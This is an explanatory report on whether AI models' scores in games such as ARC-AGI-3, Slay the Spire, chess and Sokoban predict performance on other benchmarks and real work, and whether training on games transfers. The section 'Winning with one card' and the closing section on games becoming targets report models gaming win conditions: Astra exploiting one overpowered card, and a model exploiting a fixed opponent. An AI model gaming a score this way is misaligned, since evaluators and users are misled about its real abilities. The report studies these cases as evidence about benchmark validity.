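Some of the weakness also came from the scaffold. In August, Epoch found that GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when the scaffold condensed its record earlier, at 250,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). That gain is nearly three objectives, about as much as the first guide added. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Generality Labs, a company that audits benchmarks, praised the game but warned that the setup might understate what models could learn.

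The July result didn't last. Epoch measures learning by comparing a model's score after ten playthroughs with its score when it gets only two, both of which count. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one experimental setting, and other leading models gained two or three. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* describes Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of the benchmark.

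The comparison with people is approximate, because Epoch measures people's learning as the difference between their first two playthroughs and their scored ones. People knew the first two wouldn't count, which may make their improvement look larger than it was. That error would favour people, so it is no reason to doubt that the models have caught up a good deal.

### Winning with one card

GPT-6 Astra's scores on EBR-bench jumped for a different reason. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page summarising this researcher's reports, Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The card let a player bypass much of the game, including managing fatigue and planning efficient travel. Earlier models had also used it, but none had exploited it as fully.

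Epoch calls Astra's approach legitimate, and the best human player in its study used the same card. Epoch still banned the card in September 2026 and removed it from the reference material, because it wanted to measure learning in general rather than whether a model could find "one weird trick". Epoch found that the ban made no significant difference to several other leading models' scores, so older scores are probably still comparable with newer ones.

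Someone could object that finding the card was the kind of learning the benchmark should reward. Astra found something in the rules that every earlier model had missed, much as a programmer might find an existing tool that saves a week of work. The banned result is still good evidence that Astra can find an unexpected advantage.

But people mostly read a score of 21 out of 21 as evidence about much more than that. A player can get this score by managing fatigue, travelling efficiently and choosing among conflicting objectives, all of which have some counterpart in ordinary work. A player can also get it by using the card, which doesn't help with other tasks. The score is the same either way, because the win condition only requires completing the objectives. A forecaster who saw only the perfect scores, and not how Astra won, would have credited it with skills it hadn't needed to use.

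Models also improved in ways that didn't depend on the trick. Epoch reports that, since Astra's release, frontier models have scored higher on average than the median person and have occasionally matched the best. Its published scores for recent models come from runs without the card.

A system can also learn to meet a win condition through enormous amounts of practice without gaining skills that transfer much to other tasks. In the video game Slay the Spire, the player fights a series of monsters with a deck of cards, adding new cards along the way. In *Amber Eye*, a programmer writing as 8e9f describes an engine that can only play this game. It taught itself on a desktop computer in about a month, starting with almost no knowledge of the rules. After about 13.8 million games, it won 90 of 100 runs at the highest difficulty with one of the game's characters. At an hour per game, a person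 would need more than 1,500 years of nonstop play to complete that many.

### Playing a game and programming it

General-purpose models have become good at Slay the Spire as well. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's SpireClimb, in which a model plays the game by operating a computer. The goal is clear, but reaching it takes hundreds of choices over a long run, and a card that helps in the next fight may weaken the deck later. Epoch suggests that a model that can click the right things on a screen for that long may also be better at office work done on a computer.

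Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in about six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the game at all to winning more than 90 percent of runs at the basic difficulty, with Astra at 98 percent. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20 percent and Astra 17 percent, while the other models won almost nothing. The best human players win an estimated 85 percent there. The same model can therefore look nearly perfect or far below human experts, depending on the difficulty setting. The rules provide equal structure at both difficulties, so scores can fall for reasons unrelated to structure.

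The game is nearly a decade old, and the models' training data includes a great deal about it, so Epoch also tested them on its sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35 percent of runs at the sequel's hardest difficulty, compared with about 95 percent for the best human players. This suggests that the models' success doesn't come only from what they learned about the original in training. Astra's win rate was higher than on the original, but the sequel's hardest difficulty is easier, so the increase doesn't show that Astra plays the sequel better.

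When models could barely win Slay the Spire, they could already write a version of it. In March 2026, METR (2026) had AI program a basic copy of the game. A METR researcher re-examined the result in July and found moderate problems that hadn't been obvious at first, most of which only close inspection or an experienced player would reveal. Even with these flaws, making the copy was a much larger piece of practical work than the models' record as players would have suggested they could do.

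The mismatch was more extreme on ARC-AGI-3. In the spring of 2026, models that scored below 1 percent on it were completing software tasks that take skilled people hours. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent but could manage long, complicated work, so a low score in a game doesn't show that a model has little practical ability.

The scaffold accounts for some of the mismatch. Coding agents usually work in software that their developers have tuned for them, while the standard ARC-AGI-3 scaffold discards a model's hidden reasoning between requests. But the scaffold can't easily explain all of it. OpenAI reported that changing two settings tripled its scores, and tripling GPT-5.5's 0.43 percent would have given only 1.3 percent. Programming also suits current models better than an unfamiliar game does. They were trained on vast amounts of code, users usually specify what the program should do, and error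 messages often reveal mistakes within seconds. Open-ended software work may therefore give a model more useful information than a small game with a hidden goal, even though the game has a clearer win condition.

The mismatch also appears when game scores rise. On the standard scaffold, Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. On a combined measure of coding agents from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, Astra scored 62, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, while Sol scored 55. Within that measure, Astra did much better than Sol on a test of command-line work (56 percent against 37) but slightly worse on a test of software engineering (68 against 72).

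Another comparison, Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164 on an index that combines many benchmarks, but behind it on software engineering, by 164 to 167. Astra made a real jump on ARC-AGI-3 and also improved at coding, but nobody could have worked out the size of the coding improvement from the ARC-AGI-3 jump.

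## How closely game scores track other scores across AI models

GPT-6 Astra's coding scores rose much less than its ARC-AGI-3 score, but finding out whether game scores and other scores usually rise together requires testing many models on the same benchmarks. A model that ranks high on one benchmark tends to rank high on most others. But much of this agreement comes from comparing models released years apart, so it is probably weaker among models of the same generation, which are the ones a company has to choose between.

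### Comparing two rankings

A rank correlation measures how similarly two tests order the same models. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Most of the studies below use Spearman's version. If d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests, n is the number of models and no models tie, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

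For example, *LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) reports how 13 models scored on six video games. These are the ranks of five of its reasoning models on Sokoban and on Tetris, where the player fits falling blocks together:

| Model | Rank in Sokoban | Rank in Tetris | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| o4-mini | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5 | 5 | 0 |

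The last column adds up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. The same five models rank differently on Candy Crush, a puzzle about matching sweets, and that ranking has a correlation of only 0.3 with the Sokoban ranking. Neither correlation means much with so few models, because two random orders of five would correlate at 0.7 or higher about 12 percent of the time.

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between the benchmarks in its database. It used ranks because scores on one benchmark can level off near the maximum while scores on others keep rising. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.73. The median for pairs in the same category, such as two maths benchmarks, was 0.79, only slightly higher than the 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as maths and coding.

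These medians describe benchmarks in general, because Epoch grouped benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and "other" and had no category for games. Epoch also included pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common, so some individual correlations may be as unreliable as the one between Sokoban and Tetris.

### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general factor influences performance on all the tests. Researchers now look for a similar factor in AI models. They often use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

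A large first component is another way of describing high correlations, so it isn't separate evidence. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component captures this share of the variation:

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied 12 benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.79. The formula gives 81 percent for the share of score variance that a single common factor explains, and Zhu measured 79 percent. Haznitrama and colleagues found 75 percent across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In people, the share is usually 40 to 60 percent, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

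Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a smaller first component, accounting for about half the variation in scores, from a larger set of benchmarks with more missing scores. Epoch filled in the missing scores based on similar models. All the benchmarks it lists for this component have positive and fairly even weights. BALROG, a set of games, has a weight of 0.27, while GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, has the highest at 0.30. Game scores therefore tracked general capability about as closely as science scores did.

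The second component was only borderline significant. It gives high weights to agent benchmarks, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative weights to a video-understanding benchmark (−0.35) and very hard mathematics (−0.26). The author first interpreted it as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision", and perhaps bad at maths too. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, so Epoch named it "Claudiness".

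The Factorio Learning Environment, a set of tasks in a video game about building factories, also has a high weight on the second component (0.33). Some games therefore seem to have more in common with agent benchmarks than others do, and a correlation found for one game may not apply to another.

Epoch offers two explanations for why one dimension captures so much of the variation in scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers improve them all at once because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

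In the deep world, a higher chess score is evidence of the same ability that a model uses for office work. In the contingent world, chess and office work improve together only while developers invest in both, so a high chess score from a model trained on chess alone would not indicate skill at office work. Epoch cites AlphaGo as an earlier system of this kind, which was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else.

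Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced maths. Epoch suggests that a better test would be a benchmark of something unusual that models haven't trained on. If scores still followed general capability, that would support the deep explanation.

### Release dates and model size

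Later models are better at nearly everything, which by itself makes any two benchmarks correlate. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models. If release date explains 60 percent of the variation on each of two tests, and the tests have nothing else in common, their scores will still correlate at 0.6.

The effect is strongest for benchmarks that cover a long period. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model is predicted to complete at a stated success rate. Its results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would put those two models in the same order. Epoch AI gives this as a reason for some of the high correlations it found, including on benchmarks where current models do differ.

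Researchers can subtract the trend over time from the scores and check how strongly the benchmarks still correlate. When Krakauer did this with 19 models and five benchmarks, the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variation fell from 90 to 77 percent. Zhu did it with 96 model configurations, counting the same model at different reasoning settings separately. The main factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks had in common fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. The size of that drop is very uncertain, and the true change could be anything from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33.

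Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such data is largely a proxy for the number of parameters. According to Zhu, adjusting for size lowered the average correlation in Kearns's data from 0.64 to 0.48.

In all three datasets, a good deal of agreement remained after the adjustment, so model age and size don't fully explain the general factor. But subtracting the trend also removes real progress, since newer models are better partly because they have more of whatever the tests measure. The adjusted figures are most useful for comparing models of the same age, and Zhu similarly advises buyers to compare models released at about the same time.

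Zhu also tried to predict scores on the four of the 12 benchmarks that are meant to stand for paid work. These include GDPval, which has tasks from many occupations, and Terminal-Bench, which has command-line tasks. Zhu hid each of the four in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. A plain average of the 11 explained 77 percent of the variation, compared with 46 percent for a prediction from release date and size. That is impressive, although the 11 always included the other three work benchmarks. None of the 12 is a planning game, so the result doesn't show what a game score would have added.

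### Has the factor weakened?

Krakauer also examined whether the general factor has changed over time, using four older tests: general knowledge, school maths, competition maths and writing short programs.

| Period | Models | Share captured by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
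| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

In Krakauer's interpretation, models improved evenly across tasks while developers were mainly making them bigger, and began to specialise once reasoning models arrived. If so, a score on one kind of task is now a weaker predictor of scores on other kinds than it was in 2023.

The evidence is thin, and Krakauer warns that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. When Krakauer added models to the pool one at a time, the first component's share of the variance stayed above 90 percent. That share falls only within separate periods, where the models differ less from one another. Many recent models also score close to the maximum on these older tests, which leaves little variation for a general factor to explain.

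Krakauer offers another sign that models specialise, mainly in the differences between pairs of benchmarks. After subtracting the first component from five benchmarks, Krakauer found that competition maths and hard science questions still correlated positively (0.59), as did school maths and short programs (0.53). Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24, but most of this results from the subtraction itself. If five tests have equal weights on a component, subtracting it forces the average of the remaining correlations to about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, whether or not models specialise.

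### Chess puzzles and an undisclosed game

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) contains 100 positions that appear nowhere else. To make them, Epoch's program plays the first six moves for each side at random and then lets the chess engine Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen strength. Stockfish at full strength then searches the game for positions with a single best move that the player missed. The program discards positions where the answer is an obvious capture. About one game in five yields a puzzle.

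A model receives the position as a line of text and can write up to a million tokens before submitting one move, which must match Stockfish's. When Epoch published the benchmark in December 2025, no leading model had reached 40 percent.

Epoch also gave five chess players 20 puzzles each. Two of them, rated 2400 and 2035, got 75 percent right. A player rated 2265 got 50 percent, and the other two got 47 and 40 percent. So even among human chess players, puzzle scores didn't closely follow ratings. With 20 puzzles each, though, a gap of 25 percentage points between two players could be luck.

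Epoch says that "the broader significance of chess is low". It keeps the benchmark because it plausibly tests spatial reasoning and planning, costs little to run, and still had room for models to improve. Epoch calls it a "lite" version of video-game benchmarks. A model only has to find the best move, not play on and win, which matters because models in the xiangqi endgames found the right first move far more often than they won.

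The positions are new, but a company can still prepare for the benchmark by training its models on other chess puzzles. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) makes that harder. It has the same format, with 100 positions and one best move in each, but Epoch describes the game only as a puzzle-like variant of a well-known one. Epoch also withholds the prompt, the positions and the models' transcripts.

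A secret game is close to the unusual benchmark Epoch wanted for distinguishing the deep and contingent worlds. If models' scores on it track their general capability as closely as their chess scores do, preparation for chess probably isn't why chess scores track other scores. The test would still be imperfect, because models have presumably read a lot about the well-known game the variant is based on. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the puzzles or judging how much they resemble other tasks.

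### Which games go with which tests

*LMGAME-BENCH* compared eight models' game scores with their scores on 20 other benchmarks. Sokoban scores correlated strongly with maths and coding scores, and Candy Crush scores with coding scores. Tetris and 2048, a game of sliding and merging numbered tiles, correlated most with tests of pattern recognition. Ace Attorney, a text-heavy courtroom game, correlated most with a language test. The analysis left out Super Mario Bros because its scores varied too much from run to run.

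Sokoban's correlation with maths and coding is the most relevant of these, since Sokoban is a standard planning puzzle. But three of the eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, scored zero on it, and they were the only three that didn't reason at length before answering. Such models were generally weaker at maths too, so the correlation may reflect little more than the gap between reasoning models and the rest.

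*LMGAME-BENCH* also predicted how models would rank on each game from five groups of benchmarks (language, physics, vision, maths and coding). The predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.93 for Sokoban, but only 0.30 for Super Mario Bros and 0.25 for 2048. The Sokoban figure is weak evidence of a real relationship, because the formula has six adjustable numbers and was fitted to only eight models. An ordinary regression of that size would reach about 0.85 on random data. The low correlations are more informative, because even a formula this flexible couldn't reproduce the rankings for two of the six games.

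Scores on one puzzle test can also correlate with scores on another without correlating much with general capability. Haznitrama and colleagues found that scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices had a correlation of 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of abstract puzzles from ARC Prize, but 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. The comparison with ARC-AGI-2 covered only six models.

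Model rankings on *AgentVQA* (2026), which tests the visual skills that agents need, correlated at 0.67 with those on a general test of visual reasoning, 0.59 with GPQA Diamond and 0.44 with a test of reading charts. The correlation was higher, at 0.895 across 12 models, between its spatial planning questions and an interactive benchmark of physical tasks. This suggests that a fixed set of questions can stand in for an interactive task, at least for ranking models, if both require the same kind of planning.

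### Chess among the work benchmarks

The most striking result in favour of chess comes from an independent analyst, who posted a rough clustering of Epoch's data online in 2026. The data covered 577 models and 50 benchmarks, but most models had scores on only a few benchmarks, so the analyst kept 27. For each pair of benchmarks, the analyst took the models with scores on both, converted each score into its distance from that benchmark's average, and measured how much each model's two distances differed. The analyst then used three clustering methods to sort the benchmarks into four groups.

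All three methods grouped Chess Puzzles with GDPval, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The group also included a test of multi-step work with office tools and one where people compare websites built by models. The analyst's best guess is that chess and these tasks all depend on reasoning through several steps.

METR's time horizons, the best-known measure of how long a task a model can complete, fell into a different group, with very hard maths, ARC-AGI puzzles and some other coding benchmarks. The analyst could explain that group only as a collection of difficult modern tests. So this analysis grouped chess with benchmarks that resemble paid work, but not with METR's time horizons.

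The analyst called the work an experiment and had little confidence that the groups would last. Many pairs of benchmarks shared only a few models, which makes the distances between them noisy, and the three methods disagreed about some benchmarks. How far a model scores from the average also depends on which other models took the test, so two benchmarks can look alike because similar sets of models took them. Chess Puzzles and several of its neighbours are fairly recent, which may be part of why they were grouped together.

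### What a correlation of 0.7 predicts

Suppose that game scores correlate with scores on some other test at r = 0.7, about the middle of Epoch's range. To keep the arithmetic simple, measure both in standard deviations from the average, and assume a straight-line relationship with the same scatter everywhere. The prediction for a model is then

expected score on the other test = r × game score

and the actual results scatter around it with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), or 0.71.

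A model one standard deviation above average in games should be 0.7 standard deviations above average on the other test. About two-thirds of such models will score between 0 and 1.4 standard deviations above average on that test, and about one in six will score below average. In a random pair of models, the one with the better game score also does better on the other test about 75 percent of the time.

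The correlation shrinks if the models are more alike, an effect called range restriction. If the spread of game scores is u times as large as before, the new correlation is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Suppose a comparison includes only recent models, whose game scores have half the original spread (u = 0.5). The correlation is then 0.35 / √0.6325, or about 0.44. One extra standard deviation in game scores, on the original scale, still adds 0.7 on the other test, and the scatter is still 0.71. But because the models differ less in game scores, a larger part of the variation on the other test is unrelated to game scores. Of two models, the one with the better game score does better on the other test only about 64 percent of the time.

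The models people most want to compare are often closer still. If two models' game scores differ by 0.2 standard deviations, the higher scorer has about a 55 percent chance of also scoring higher on the other test, barely better than a coin toss.

Leading models have similar overall scores. Epoch AI scales its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On that scale, Jaeho Lee gave GPT-6 Astra a lead of only two points over Claude Fable 5.1, with GPT-5.6 Sol another two points behind. Astra set a record in maths but trailed Fable in software engineering, and differences like these can easily decide which model is better for a job.

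Momentè and colleagues found something similar among older open models. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, each with about 70 billion parameters, scored nearly the same on two large question-answering benchmarks but very differently in several dialogue games.

Some rankings of similar models may be too unstable to correlate with other scores. In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) had seven models play 100 games adapted from popular apps. The top six all scored far below people, and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so they might finish in a different order if they played again.

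A benchmark with 100 puzzles measures each model imprecisely, and *AgentVQA* used only 150 to 250 questions from each of the benchmarks it was compared with. This noise lowers correlations, so the true relationships may be somewhat stronger than the published figures. More precise measurement would not remove range restriction, though, because the models would still be similar.

### Benchmarks that predict benchmarks

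Epoch's correlation of 0.73 is higher than the figure of about 0.5 that psychologists get when they compare cognitive tests with everyday functioning, but the two aren't directly comparable. The psychologists tried to measure daily life, while Epoch and nearly all the studies above compared benchmarks with other benchmarks.

Two benchmarks can share features that real work lacks, such as a clearly stated task and a fixed way of scoring the result. GDPval and SWE-bench Verified resemble paid work much more than chess does, but a person may still reject code that passes SWE-bench's automatic tests. A high correlation between chess scores and scores on these benchmarks is therefore only partial evidence that chess scores correlate with performance on real work.

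Krakauer points out that laboratories also optimise for known benchmarks, which has no counterpart in the psychology of human intelligence. If a company works on both SWE-bench and maths contests before a release, the two scores will rise together even if neither skill helps the other. Performance on work that no benchmark covers may not improve with them.

Combined scores can make the agreement look stronger than it is. Epoch's index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks in the analysis, which Epoch notes is unsurprising because the index is built from them. *The Price of Intelligence* reports a correlation of 0.93 between its capability scale and Epoch's index across 504 models. The scale's correlation with people's preferences on LMArena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, was 0.70 across 69 models. The two sets of models differ, so the figures aren't strictly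 comparable, but one would expect a lower correlation when the outcome isn't another benchmark.

Mantell and Stewart describe an October 2026 trial in which Epoch tested six models on 11 realistic tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The verdict on whether AI could automate Epoch was "not yet". *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a later round, none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

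These trials measure how well each model performed, and a high rank on the index did not guarantee acceptable performance. Six models are too few to show how closely rankings in games follow rankings at work. If the true correlation were 0.7, a sample of six could easily produce anything from about −0.2 to 0.96. With 50 models, the range would still be about 0.5 to 0.8, and nobody has yet compared 50 models' game scores with their results on the same real job.

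## Whether training on games improves other work

A training experiment can show whether practice at a game improves performance on other tasks, which correlations across models can't. Researchers test a model on another task, train it on the game, and then repeat the test. If the score rises, the model has probably learned a skill from the game that is useful in both tasks.

A high correlation between scores on games and scores on other work doesn't guarantee that training on games will improve that work. People with large vocabularies tend to read well, but memorising a list of rare words before a vocabulary test won't make anyone a much better reader. In *Game2Real-Bench*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models that can interpret images and found a correlation of 0.935 between scores on simple visual games and scores on questions about real photos and videos. But when four of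 the models saw a solved game before each real question, all four got worse at noticing fine detail. Several improved at questions with interlocking constraints, and average accuracy fell slightly. Seeing one solved game is a much weaker intervention than training, but the result shows that scores on a game can track scores on another task even when seeing the game doesn't help with that task.

Much of the correlation also comes from the wide range of models tested, from one with 2 billion parameters to the leading commercial systems. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Gemini 3.1 Pro in all four game categories but lost to it in three of the four matching categories of questions about real images.

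### How a model practises

Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in the better attempts more likely. A common version compares each attempt's score R with the average of its group:

advantage = R − average R

If one of four attempts solves a Sokoban puzzle and scores 1, its advantage is 0.75, and each failed attempt gets −0.25. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model has nothing to learn from. A clear win condition supplies the scores for this calculation, which makes a game easy to train on as well as to evaluate.

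Training on games can raise a model's scores on other tasks for trivial reasons, such as the model learning to answer in the required format. A good experiment therefore includes a second copy of the model trained on something other than games, for comparison.

### Sokoban and an online shop

*LMGAME-BENCH* includes a training experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The researchers trained one copy on simplified Sokoban and another on simplified Tetris. They then tested both copies on other tasks, including WebShop, a simulated shop where an agent has to find a product that matches a request.

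| Test | Before training | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 6 × 6 board | 11.3% | 24.2% | 13.3% |
| Sokoban, 8 × 8 board | 5.9% | 9.0% | 6.7% |
| Blocksworld, in words | 64.7% | 64.1% | 66.2% |
| Blocksworld, as a two-dimensional grid | 9.0% | 29.5% | 15.2% |
| WebShop | 7.0% | 19.1% | 13.4% |
| School maths | 89.5% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| Database queries | 25.0% | 17.5% | 19.8% |

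Sokoban training more than tripled the score on Blocksworld drawn as a grid, but didn't improve the score on Blocksworld described in words. If the model had become better at planning, both should have improved. It may have learned mainly to read grids, but that wouldn't explain the gain in WebShop. The experiment didn't include a copy of the model trained on something other than a game, so the WebShop gain could also come from general practice at acting over several turns.

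A later experiment at Meta found the opposite effect on WebShop. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) first gave Llama 3.1 8B a short round of WebShop training because the model almost never succeeded there. They then trained it on Sokoban, which raised its Sokoban success rate by 36 percentage points, from 12.5 percent, but lowered its WebShop success rate from 34.4 to 15.0 percent.

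The models' different starting points probably explain much of the disagreement. The Qwen model had little shopping skill to lose, while the Llama model had just learned to shop and seems to have lost part of that skill. A second version of the Llama model was also trained on recorded attempts at WebShop and two other tasks before the Sokoban training. Its WebShop score then fell only from 38.3 to 34.0 percent.

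In some cases, training on realistic tasks harmed other skills more than training on games did. Training the first version of the model on WebShop cut its success at simulated household tasks from 25.8 to 10.8 percent, while training it on Sokoban cut success only to 20.5 percent. Overall, Sokoban training preserved other skills better than either shopping or household training did. As with psychologists' lifelike tests, a task's resemblance to daily life did not reliably predict what would carry over.

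The Meta researchers suspect that two other properties matter more: how much information the agent has to read at each step, and how long a plan it needs. They tested the first by adding irrelevant details during training, such as the colour of a wall in a household task. With these details, the model scored 24.8 percent on WebShop after Sokoban training, compared with 15.0 percent without them, but this was still well below its score before training. They studied only four environments and call their evidence indicative.

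### Self-play and exam scores

Larger gains have come from self-play, in which a model plays against copies of itself and so always has an opponent of about its own strength. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models this way on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (which has only three cards) and a simple negotiation game, then tested them on eight maths, science and general-knowledge benchmarks.

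Self-play raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions, from 34.0 to 44.5 percent. Another copy, trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model, reached 39.7 percent, so imitation alone gave about half the gain. For a model that had already learned to reason at length, self-play raised the average only from 60.4 to 61.8 percent. Games may mostly teach a base model habits that other training also teaches, in which case today's leading models would have less to gain.

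The poker game suggests that one of those habits might be working out expected values. For example, a player with the lowest card who faces a bet can't win, so calling loses two chips and folding loses one. Late in training, models did this kind of calculation in 78 percent of the games analysed, but in only 28 percent of maths solutions. Another habit was going through a problem case by case, which models did about equally often in games (72 percent) and maths (71 percent).

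*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B on two competitive games and one cooperative game, and the model's average over seven exams rose from 60.7 to 62.8 percent. About 85 percent of the net gain came from one test of algebra word problems, where the score rose from 39.8 to 52.0. The untrained model had scored 80.7 on that test as part of a system in which models debate their answers, so its low score when working alone may have been due more to how it answered than to weak algebra.

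Other experiments report gains on exams. *Play to Generalize* (2025) found that training on Snake and a rotation game improved answers to maths questions that include images. In *Game-RL* (2025), a model improved more at geometry and functions after training on 5,000 questions based on games than after training on 8,000 questions about those subjects. In *Orak* (2025), Park, Kim and colleagues trained smaller models on games played by larger ones, and report improvements in maths, web tasks and unseen games.

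### From exams to software work

*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the effect of training on games from the effect of training in general. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 games drawn with text symbols, another on 100 maths problems and a third on 100 programming problems. They tested all three on Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles whose answers a program can check.

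The original model got 56.0 percent right, compared with 59.0 percent for the copy trained on programming, 62.3 percent for the copy trained on maths and 63.5 percent for the copy trained on games. The maths and games copies differed by only 1.2 percentage points, and the maths copy did better when answers had to be much shorter. Some of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit, which the original model hit in 22.6 percent of its answers and the games copy in 6.5 percent. The maths and programming copies also hit the limit less often than the original.

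The gain on puzzles did not extend to maths contests or to the software problems in SWE-bench.

| Test | Before game training | After game training | 95% range for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym | 56.0% | 63.5% | +6.6 to +8.3 |
| Maths contests | 78.6% | 78.4% | −2.5 to +2.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 9.6% | 7.2% | −4.8 to 0.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro (576 problems) | 8.0% | 8.9% | −1.6 to +3.3 |

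These ranges make a large gain in software work unlikely for this model. A larger model might still benefit, since a model that solves fewer than one problem in ten may lack the basic programming knowledge it needs to make use of better planning. The ranges also come from only one training run, and another might give different results.

*Connect the Dots* (2026) reports a more hopeful preliminary result. After Qwen3-8B trained on a variant of Frozen Lake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, it also improved at unfamiliar tasks in a simulated computer terminal. But none of these experiments tested open-ended work. Even in the shopping and software tasks, the agent had a set goal and a program judged the result.

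### Chess lessons and memory training in people

Psychologists have asked the same question about people for much longer. They use the term "far transfer" for improvement on tasks very different from the ones practised. In *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?*, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet (2016) pooled 24 studies of schoolchildren. Chess lessons appeared to raise scores in maths, reading and general cognitive skills by about a third of a standard deviation.

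However, almost none of the studies had both a group that carried on as normal and an active control group that spent the same time on another new activity. Without an active control, the benefit might come from the novelty of the lessons, an enthusiastic teacher or the children's expectations. *Chess in Schools* (2016), by John Jerrim and colleagues, reported a trial in 100 English primary schools. A year after the lessons ended, the children who had learned chess did no better in maths than the others.

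Studies of working-memory training more often include active control groups. Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme (2016) pooled 145 comparisons in *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence or Other Measures of "Far Transfer"*. People got better at memory tasks similar to the ones they had practised, but they showed no convincing improvement over active control groups in reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic.

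The copy trained on maths in *GlyphBench* acts as an active control group, and including it makes a similar difference. Game training appears to add 7.4 points compared with no training, but only 1.2 compared with maths training. The human results can't settle the question, though, because people and models learn too differently. The game-trained copy made about 100,000 attempts at games, while the English children had around 30 hours of lessons.

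### When the game becomes the target

If practice raises a game score much more than it improves other abilities, the score becomes a worse guide to those abilities. For example, in *SPIRAL*, one copy of the model trained only against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Its win rate against that opponent rose from zero to 62.5 percent, but its exam scores levelled off after improving at first. Liu, Yu and colleagues conclude that it had learned to exploit a fixed opponent, much as GPT-6 Astra exploited one overpowered card in Earthborne Rangers.

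Chess shows how badly this can distort a ranking. In *ChessArena* (2025), researchers trained Qwen3-8B first on chess discussions and stronger models' analyses, then on 56,000 positions. The reward was a weighted sum:

reward = 0.1 × correct format + 0.3 × legal move + 0.6 × top move

Each term was 1 or 0, and the chess engine Stockfish chose the top moves. The trained model reached a rating of 1776, compared with 1335 for the original Qwen3-8B, 1686 for GPT-4.1 and 1654 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The trained model's rating is based on only 16 games and could be off by nearly 200 points. Still, anyone who used these ratings to choose a model for office work might pick a small model trained on chess over GPT-4.1.

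The specialist also depended more on being shown a list of legal moves, which the models had in all the games behind these ratings. Without the list, the specialist's rating fell by 304 points and GPT-4.1's by 63. The specialist lost nine of its 16 games without the list, each time because it failed to produce a legal move.

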